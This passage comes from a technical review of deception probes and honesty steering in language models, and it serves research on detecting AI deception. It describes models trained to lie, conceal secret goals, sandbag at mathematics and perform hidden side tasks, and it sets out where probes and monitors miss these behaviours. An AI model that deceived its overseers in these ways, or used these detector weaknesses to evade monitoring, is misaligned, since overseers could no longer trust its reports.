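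Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size is a plausible reason for the difference. Cooney and colleagues provide some support for this. They prompted 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie, and tested four detectors on them. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

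*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that its probes detect whether the model is working under a deceptive prompt, not whether it succeeds in deceiving. The paper suggests using them to monitor intent, since they could flag a model even when its output is correct. This use is less helpful when the prompt contains no deceptive instruction. Probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs fail when the style changes slightly, but adding four styles to the training data made them work on new styles.

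Natarajan and colleagues tested the default instructed-pairs probe on ten deception datasets, using replies from Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly asks for lies, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark that covers known facts. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the honesty vector's direction didn't capture it.

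An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe tended to rate truthful replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify true statements as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The three-vector model predicts this for an honesty vector with a strong compliance component, which gives a liar's true statements lower honesty scores than the false ones.

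Matching the training prompts to the kind of deception helped. A pair of prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697, and using the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. But the researchers chose these pairs by their scores on the test data. When they chose a pair on one half of a dataset, it came first on the other half in only 45% of cases. A single pair chosen in advance for all ten datasets averaged 0.721, which is a better estimate of performance when the kind of lie isn't known beforehand.

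### Harmless text that sets off a detector

A detector built with Zou and colleagues' method on Mistral-7B, a small open chat model, works well when a user asks for a fact or a lie. On a scale where 1 is completely honest, about three quarters of the scores for facts are above 0.8, and about three quarters of those for lies are below 0.1. The detector also responds to more than the request. When a user asked the model to make something up about Shakespeare's works, it instead gave a true answer about his influence on literature, and the scores stayed on the honest side.

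But the detector also fires on a lot of harmless text, including fiction and correct answers to coding and reasoning questions. It fired strongly while the model wrote a program to print "do as i say" ten times, but much less when the phrase was "hello world". It fired more on a subtraction problem about "qubiots", an invented word, than on the same problem about dollars. It also fired on the answer "No" to "Do you like dogs?", but not on "Yes".

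The detector may fire whenever the model does something other than recall a familiar fact. That would explain why it fires on made-up answers about a "Grinmoss Potion" as well as on unusual code. It would also make the detector much less useful for catching lies, because most of what people ask a chat model to do isn't recalling facts.

Adding training pairs that contrasted fiction with lies, and labelling the fiction as honest, stopped the false alarms on fiction for logistic regression. It didn't work for the principal component or the difference of means, probably because fiction and lies differ in many superficial ways that affect those methods more. The improvement didn't carry over to reasoning questions, so a developer might need training examples of every kind of harmless text the model writes.

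Natarajan and colleagues report that *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) confirmed that instructed-pairs probes pick up spurious correlations, and that these probes often flag innocent fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues' own default probe also flagged fiction.

### Answers that training has censored

In most tests, researchers gave the model a reason to lie. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used two Qwen3 models that their Chinese developer had trained to censor political subjects. The models often state falsehoods about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. Another model generated 960 questions, from which the researchers selected 100 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately.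 They kept 90 of these for testing and collected over 1,500 facts that the answers could mention.

To find out how many of the facts the models had learned, the researchers tried to get them to state more of them. Over ten replies per question, the smaller model normally stated 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it stated 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Putting 16 truthful answers on other topics into the prompt was also very effective. But ordinary chat examples helped too, so this method may work mainly by disrupting the censorship.

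Whether the censored answers are lies depends on the definition of belief. Von Klinski and colleagues assume that a model believes whatever its ordinary persona says consistently. By that definition, a falsehood that the model repeats every time is sincere, so it is not a lie. The facts that fine-tuning brought out suggest that this definition leaves out some of what a model knows.

To detect lies, Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on true statements that followed an instruction to provide either "factual and accurate" or "false and inaccurate" information. They compared these probes with asking the model to judge its own answer. The probes were nearly as accurate as the model's own judgment for the smaller model, but less accurate for Qwen3-32B.

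The models did best when the prompt presented their answer as another model's work, and came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, on the same task. Asking Qwen3-32B directly whether its last response had been inaccurate produced more false alarms. When asked this way, the smaller model labeled its truthful answers inaccurate more often than its untruthful ones.

This is good evidence that an instructed-pairs probe can detect falsehoods without an instruction to lie, since none of its training pairs concerned censored topics. But the test was not completely blind, because the researchers tried ten prompt pairs and every layer, and chose among them partly by their performance on ten other censored questions. A probe's clearest advantage here is that it takes less compute than asking the model, which often has to write a long response.

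The labels partly accounted for omissions. A truthful reply had to mention more than half of the known facts and contradict none, while an untruthful one could mention at most half. The researchers also required an overall honesty score to agree, and excluded replies for which the measures conflicted. Those replies may well include many of the half-truths that are hardest to detect.

*Telling FIBS* used the same 90 questions to test probes trained on a much larger collection of falsehoods. All of its probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But it kept only the replies that a judge model rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, so this test also leaves out the harder cases in between. The paper's definition of a falsehood explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

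Its method nevertheless suggests a way to catch omissions. The researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". For the battery seller, the question could be "Did you leave out anything the customer would want to know?" Answering "No" would then be a false statement, which a truth direction could detect even if the sales pitch contained no false statements.

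The paper uses a similar method to detect hidden actions. After each step, an AI agent is asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probe detected secret side tasks with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But the agents were instructed to carry out those side tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about detecting deception that a model chooses for itself.

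### Models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep secrets, then questioned them without telling them to lie. One kind believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms such as "allée" when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, it writes that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing it.

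The table compares median results for these models with results for models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation at the model's answer to that question. The third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions.

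| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-pairs probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instructed-pairs probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but the cut-off the researchers had set on ordinary chat was nearly useless. Choosing a better cut-off would require examples of the lies in question, which someone monitoring a new model wouldn't have.

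The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a prompt, the instructed-pairs probe did poorly too, so it probably doesn't generalise to this kind of denial. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests fine-tuning caused its drop. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the researchers kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours such a judge.

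Cooney and colleagues report that *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of prompted and trained lies, also found near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. They caution that some models in such benchmarks may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For example, a Liars' Bench model meant to secretly believe that the user is male assumed a male user in only 49% of the new situations they tested. If a model has only learned to give a certain reply, a detector that finds no lie may be right.

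*Telling FIBS* got much better results on a set of models that included seven from Cooney and colleagues. Its most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, and a score based only on the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying the lie had a median of 0.913. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the questions or the choice of examples. The probe may also have benefited from its training on about 153,000 transcripts and its ability to combine many layers and tokens.

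A probe could also succeed on these models just by detecting that a question is about something they were trained on. The model with a separate free-tier persona secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, only to enterprise customers, but it denies having this goal to both enterprise customers and free-tier users. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of honest replies, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier users. Familiarity with Bird Labs can't explain the difference, because the same model denies the same goal in both cases.

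The probe did worst on a model that underperforms at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. The paper argues that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. However, the example also makes the model's denial contradict earlier text, and most of the probe's training data consists of falsehoods of that kind.

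### A direction from deception the model chose

Researchers could build a vector from lies that the model chose to tell, instead of hoping that one built from instructions will transfer to them. Glover describes such a direction in *Caught and Corrected*. The post reports results from CapSen AI, the company Glover founded, and has not been peer reviewed, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

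The experiment used 48 scenarios about sales pressure, an agent's own failures, and findings that threaten the model's continued use. In each one, the model is given an inconvenient fact and then asked about it directly, with no instruction to lie. Another model graded about 6,900 replies as honest or deceptive. The direction is the difference between the average activations for honest and deceptive replies, taken over the answer at one middle layer.

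Glover compared honest and deceptive replies only within the same scenario, and tested each scenario with a direction built from the other scenarios. The AUROCs were 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe using only reply length scored between 0.58 and 0.68, so length explains little of the result.

The direction had a cosine of 0.98 to 1.00 with one built only from grades for concealment, and Glover concludes that it mainly detects concealment. But if most deceptive replies conceal the fact, the two sets of grades divide the replies in almost the same way. The averages computed from those divisions would then be similar however the model represents deception.

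A concealment detector would still be useful where a truth direction is weakest. Glover's direction has the opposite weakness, since it misses flat falsehoods that involve little concealment. Using Glover's direction with a truth direction might catch more lies than either would alone. Glover's combined detector instead paired the direction with a monitor that reads the text, and it reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99.

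Glover also steered the models with the direction while the prompt ordered them to hide the problem. The share of honest replies rose from at most 7% to 77%, 89% and 99% for the three Gemma models, and to 88% for Llama. Adding a request for honesty to the prompt gave only 1% to 11%. Steering worked at three to nine layers per model, whereas detection worked at 17 to 60. Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. For two of the models, the most effective vector was built from grades for falsehood, so the highest figures may not all come from the direction used for detection.

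Some of this success could come from a simpler property than honesty. In the sales scenarios and the reports of failure, the honest answer is bad news, so a direction for "admit something bad" would do well at both detection and steering. In one example, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, but the steered model said that it "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The grader rated this reply fully honest, although the stated defect supports neither claim.

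A better test would include scenarios where the truth is reassuring and the incentive is to cause alarm. For instance, a mechanic could earn more by inventing a fault in a customer's car. Steering towards honesty should make the mechanic say the car is fine, while steering towards bad news should make the lie more likely.

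## Changing answers by adding each direction

Steering with an honesty vector and steering with a truth direction use nearly the same arithmetic. At one or more layers, the experimenter replaces the activation h at each token with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way. Zou and colleagues tried this with their honesty vector on a model that they had asked for a fact about the world. Normally it named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted the vector, it wrote that the highest mountain was in the United States. When they told the model to lie but added the vector, it went back to Everest.

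Because v is the same for every question, adding it can't give the model the answer to any of them. It can only change how the model uses information it already has. Adding v could make the model more candid, but it could also make the model more careful or change how the model interprets the question.

### Shifting selected attention heads

Li and colleagues call their version inference-time intervention (ITI). It changes the outputs of a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. If x is the residual stream before a layer's attention heads and x′ is the stream after them, then

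x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ( Attₕ(Pₕx) + α σₕ θₕ )

Pₕ maps the residual stream into the smaller space of head h, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back to the residual stream. The added term is α σₕ θₕ, where θₕ is the head's truth direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is the number of standard deviations to shift by. If σₕ is 0.2 and α is 15, the head's output moves 3 units along θₕ. For heads that the experimenter doesn't select, θₕ is zero.

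Li and colleagues selected the 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads with the most accurate probes. They set α to 15 after trying a range of values on a tenth of the TruthfulQA questions. They added the same shift each time the model generated a token.

A shift of fifteen standard deviations pushes the activation far beyond that of a typical true answer. If the scores in the best head are normally distributed, its accuracy of 83% implies that the average scores for true and false answers are less than two standard deviations apart. The model probably still works after the shift because each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

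ITI adds one constant vector per layer, because α σₕ θₕ does not depend on the text. Li and colleagues point out that a developer could store these vectors in the model's existing bias terms with almost no added computation. ITI therefore makes the same kind of change as ordinary residual-stream steering but chooses the vector differently.

### Truth directions and "I have no comment"

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along several directions and had it write answers to TruthfulQA questions. One fine-tuned GPT-3 model classified each answer as true or not, and another classified it as informative or not. The combined score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so these scores are mainly useful for comparing the directions.

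| Direction added | α | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Mass-mean | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% |

The best strength α differs for each direction. Adding the random direction at the same strength as the mass-mean direction did almost nothing, so the gain must depend on the vector's direction. The mass-mean direction also worked clearly better than the probe's weights. Marks and Tegmark later found the same when they steered judgements about Spanish words.

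An answer of "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative, so a model could get a perfect truth score by refusing every question. Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful, which they measured by counting these refusals. We can estimate the share of informative answers by dividing the combined score by the truth score. For LLaMA-7B with the mass-mean direction, this share fell only from about 97% to 94%.

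Steering reduced the share of informative answers more in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B. Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. In Alpaca, another model fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, the share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, and the share of informative answers fell by less than two points. Refusals therefore explain some of the gain in Vicuna but very little in Alpaca.

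The refusals are partly due to the prompt, which told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain and included one example of such a reply. A direction that made the model follow this instruction more closely would raise the truth score without changing what the model represents as true. This would be another form of the compliance problem that affects truth probes.

In the superstition category, steering changed 8 of 22 answers from false to true and none from true to false. When asked about stepping on cracks in the pavement, the unsteered model answered that you will break your mother's back. The steered model answered that you "may break your leg", which counted as true. But on a question about where it never stops raining, steering only changed the answer from the rain forest to the desert, which is also false.

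### Honesty vectors on the same benchmark

Zou and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat on every TruthfulQA question with the same reading vector, which they had built from Alpaca's general tasks.

*Representation Engineering* also tests a *contrast vector*, computed separately for each input. The model processes the input once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and the vector is the difference between the two sets of activations. Steering several layers requires starting with the earliest and recomputing the difference for each later one, because the earlier changes affect it. This method takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary answer. The paper's LoRRA method avoids this extra computation by fine-tuning small additional weight matrices to reproduce the effect.

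| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector produced the largest gain, but its result is weaker evidence for a general honesty direction. The model may prepare an answer it rates as correct under the truthful instruction and one it rates as wrong under the untruthful instruction, so the difference can contain information about which answer it rates as correct for that particular question. Adding the difference would strengthen that answer even if the model had no common direction for honesty. The reading vector can't work this way, so its smaller gain of 6.5 points in the 13-billion-parameter model is more relevant to what an honesty vector does.

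The 42.3% from Li and colleagues' mass-mean direction and the 42.4% from Zou and colleagues' reading vector are not comparable. Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter base model that wrote its own answers, which other models judged for truth and informativeness. Zou and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter chat model and scored whether it assigned the highest probability to the correct option. Li and colleagues also built their directions from other TruthfulQA questions, while Zou and colleagues deliberately used unrelated tasks.

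The multiple-choice scores for the two 7-billion-parameter models are more comparable. The mass-mean direction raised the score by 3.1 points, from 25.7% to 28.8%, and the reading vector raised it by the same amount, from 31.0% to 34.1%. The models still differ in their training, and the equal gains are probably a coincidence. But the much larger gain in Li and colleagues' written answers doesn't show that truth directions steer better than honesty vectors.

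### Three ways to score higher on TruthfulQA

A higher score on TruthfulQA doesn't show what a vector encodes, because steering could raise the score in several ways. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Steering might make the model more candid, so that it stops repeating a superstition it doesn't believe. It might also make the model more cautious, so that it declines to comment, or help it recall facts, so that it finds an answer it would otherwise have missed. With steering, the model answered that the pieces will break, which suggests a fourth possibility, that steering makes it take questions more literally.

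One result from Li and colleagues suggests that steering changes how the model answers. When they used only 5% of the questions to build and tune the directions, steering raised the share of true written answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy only rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. Better recall of facts should have raised both. Worked examples in the prompt did raise both, to 49.5% and 32.5% respectively.

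Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA, without adjustment, to other question sets where the model only ranks possible answers. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are harder to explain by caution, because a model can't improve its score on these tests by refusing to answer. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers to sound plausible, so the directions may have made the model less likely to rank plausible falsehoods highly.

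### Measuring knowledge, refusals and belief separately

We need to measure more than the share of true answers to distinguish the explanations. This table shows the effect each change should have on its own.

| Steering makes the model | Questions it can't normally answer | Refusals | Answers to neutral questions | Contradictions of its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More candid | No more correct answers | More only where it doesn't know | Unchanged | Fewer |
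| More cautious | Fewer answers of any kind | More, even on easy questions | Unchanged where it still answers | Fewer, because it evades |
| Better at recall | More correct answers | Unchanged or fewer | More accurate | Unchanged |

For the second column, researchers can collect questions that the unsteered model gets wrong across many attempts and wordings, even when it has no reason to lie. If the steered model answers them correctly, the vector has done something other than make the model more candid.

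The last two columns require a measure of belief separate from what the model asserts under pressure. The MASK benchmark provides one, so better recall alone shouldn't raise its honesty score. More caution could still raise it, because a refusal doesn't contradict any belief. Researchers should therefore also report how often the model evades the question. They should measure belief with and without steering, in case the vector also changes the model's answers to neutral prompts.

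Góral and colleagues tested steering on MASK with a strength that follows a bell curve across layers, peaking at one depth and fading on either side. In two of the models, this worked better than spreading the same total strength evenly, randomly or over a fixed block of layers. How much steering helps therefore depends on the layers where it is applied as well as on the vector.

### Training the vector into the model

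Ackerman compared adding an honesty vector with fine-tuning Llama-2-13b-chat to produce activations closer to that vector. In this method, *representation tuning*, the training loss includes the term

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

which is zero when the activation h points the same way as the honesty vector v, and 0.5 when it points the opposite way. A second, smaller term rewards the correct answer and keeps the text from degenerating. Ackerman also fine-tuned a "truth-tuned" model on the same statements to give correct answers, with no term for the vector.

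On two-choice questions about misconceptions from TruthfulQA, adding the vector had little effect, while representation tuning significantly improved accuracy. Ackerman then tested the models on two sets of open-ended prompts. The first had 20 questions that posed moral dilemmas, and the second had 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, for example as a travel agent selling stays at a dirty resort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 compared each reply with one from the original model and chose the more honest. The table shows Claude's choices on the second set. The remaining comparisons were ties.

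| Model compared with the original | Comparison model more honest | Original more honest |
|---|---|---|
| Steered with the vector | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Truth-tuned | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| Representation-tuned | 71.4% | 19.1% |

Only the representation-tuned model was significantly more honest than the original. Its advantage over direct steering wasn't significant, even with both sets combined, so the experiment doesn't establish that tuning works better than steering on open-ended prompts.

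The difference between the two tuned models is more informative. Both learned from the same true and false statements, but only the one trained towards the honesty vector became more candid in conversation. Ackerman describes that model as compulsively earnest in situations that call for a white lie. Learning to answer factual questions correctly apparently doesn't make a model more willing to admit that a resort is dirty. However, the samples were small, and the other models used to judge honesty may score blunt answers as more honest.

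### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

Adding the same vector to every token can damage text that was already honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests two methods that leave a token alone unless its score along the honesty direction falls below a cut-off m. If the score is p = h·v, with v of length 1, the first method moves it to a fixed target τ on the honest side:

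h′ = h + (τ − p)v, if p < m

The second method reflects the score p across the cut-off m, so the shift is proportional to m − p. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 2. The first method moves a token that scores −3 to 2, while an exact reflection moves it to 3. The first method also moves a token that scores −0.1 to 2, but an exact reflection moves it only to 0.1.

The researchers collected replies that Llama-3.3-70B wrote in 50 scenarios under an honest or a malicious system prompt. They fitted a logistic regression to this data and used its weights as the direction. Directions of this kind steered poorly in several earlier experiments, but this one succeeded. The penalty on large weights may have helped, because a strong penalty brings the logistic regression direction closer to the difference of means.

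All the methods substantially raised the share of honest answers on MASK. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered model's replies to the unsteered model's on ordinary tasks. A rate of 50% means no loss of quality.

| Method | Honest answers on MASK | Preferred on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% |
| Same vector for every token | 77.1% | About 9% |
| Move to a target | 81.2% | About 9% |
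| Reflect across the cut-off | 75.5% | About 42% |

The method with the best honesty score damaged the model's ability at least as much as steering every token did, because ordinary text often scored near or below the cut-off. Honesty-based lie detectors have a similar problem when they flag harmless fiction or code. Reflection makes only small changes near the cut-off, so it scores a few points lower on honesty but preserves much more of the model's ability. It seems the better choice for a model meant for ordinary work.

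On MASK, the gains were largest for facts that the model knew or that the prompt supplied, and smaller for questions about statistics. The researchers also steered the impostors in a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors win by deceiving the crew. The crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. The target method also damaged ordinary replies, so the 95% may be partly due to weaker play. The 80% is therefore better evidence that the impostors became more candid.

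Ordinary honesty vectors might not do as well, because a direction built from the model's own replies can mix truth with stance. MASK can show that adding such a direction makes the model contradict its beliefs less often, but not whether the truth component or the stance component is responsible.

### Changing the model's judgement but not its behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio compared five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in October 2026. Two used the difference of means and two used logistic regression. One of each type read the last token, and the other averaged over tokens. The fifth was a logistic regression that also learned how much weight to give each token. The deception probes were trained on instructed pairs, so they are honesty vectors that point towards deception.

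The averaged logistic regression was the best detector on the two unfamiliar test sets combined, with an AUROC of 0.722. For steering, Bajwa and Poesio tested the three probes that use all the tokens. They scaled each direction so that a strength of +1 moves the average honest activation to the average deceptive one along that direction.

They measured the effect in two ways. First, they showed the model an honest transcript, steered only the activations of that transcript, and asked whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. If D is the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO", the normalised effect is

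(D_steered − D_honest) / (D_deceptive − D_honest)

Suppose D averages −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones. If steering raises the honest average to −0.2, the effect is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, or half the original difference between the two averages. In a second test, the steered model wrote its own reply, and another model rated how deceptive the reply was from 1 to 10.

The difference of means changed the model's judgement the most. On Roleplaying, the test set where characters have a reason to lie, its effect at a strength of +2 was 0.349. But the ratings of the model's own replies hardly changed, moving by at most 1.3 points from an unsteered average of 6.7 on Roleplaying and by at most 1.4 from an average of 2.1 on the other set. At strengths of +2 and −2, the replies on Roleplaying became much less coherent.

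Bajwa and Poesio caution that they tested only whether steering induces deception, not whether it suppresses it. But the model's written replies on Roleplaying were already fairly deceptive without steering, so negative strengths in effect tested steering towards honesty. The small change there is discouraging, although it comes from one small model and 24 replies per setting.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers steered towards sycophancy with the difference of means at a strength of +1, the rating of the model's replies to unfamiliar mathematics questions rose from about 1 to 9.42, but the effect on its judgement was negative. An experiment that measures how a model judges text therefore can't replace a test of what the model writes.

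### Prompts and fine-tuning as competitors

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (November 2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared steering with simpler ways to make a model honest. They tested Claude models in five settings. In one, Claude gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want to cause harm. Another comes from MASK. The other three use models fine-tuned to hide their mathematical ability, a secret instruction or a secret goal. None of the methods could use examples of honest or dishonest answers from these settings.

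The average honesty rate was 27% without any intervention. Fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised it to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as code or ordinary web text, helped much less, so the models didn't become more honest just by forgetting how they had learned to lie.

Activation steering also increased honesty, but by less than the best prompts and fine-tuning. The steered model was much worse at judging whether transcripts contained falsehoods, with an average AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.82 without steering. Adding random noise to the activations generally didn't increase honesty, except in the model that hid its mathematical ability.

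The steering vector may not have been very good. Wang and colleagues took it from a single pair of replies, one in which the model admitted having harmful goals and one in which it denied having them, and added it at a middle layer. They found that this pair worked better than the simpler ones they tried, but a vector from a single pair is much more likely to reflect irrelevant differences than one from the 50 scenarios used for selective steering. They warn that methods that failed in their tests might work with more development.

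The selective steering results are encouraging, but they don't overturn Anthropic's ranking, because they come from different models and the MASK comparison includes only steering methods and the unsteered model. Both the selective steering vector and Anthropic's fine-tuning data came from prompts that encourage deception, much like MASK's, so both methods had an advantage on that benchmark.

Prompts with worked examples seem to work much better than plain requests for honesty. Zou and colleagues found that asking for truthful answers didn't improve multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, and asking for honesty had little effect in Glover's experiments with self-chosen deception. Worked examples were the best single prompting method in Anthropic's tests. In Li and colleagues' limited-data experiment, LLaMA-7B had a combined score of 49.5% with examples, 43.5% with steering and 51.4% with both.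 Since examples don't require access to a model's activations, steering should have to beat them as well as the unsteered model before a developer chooses it.
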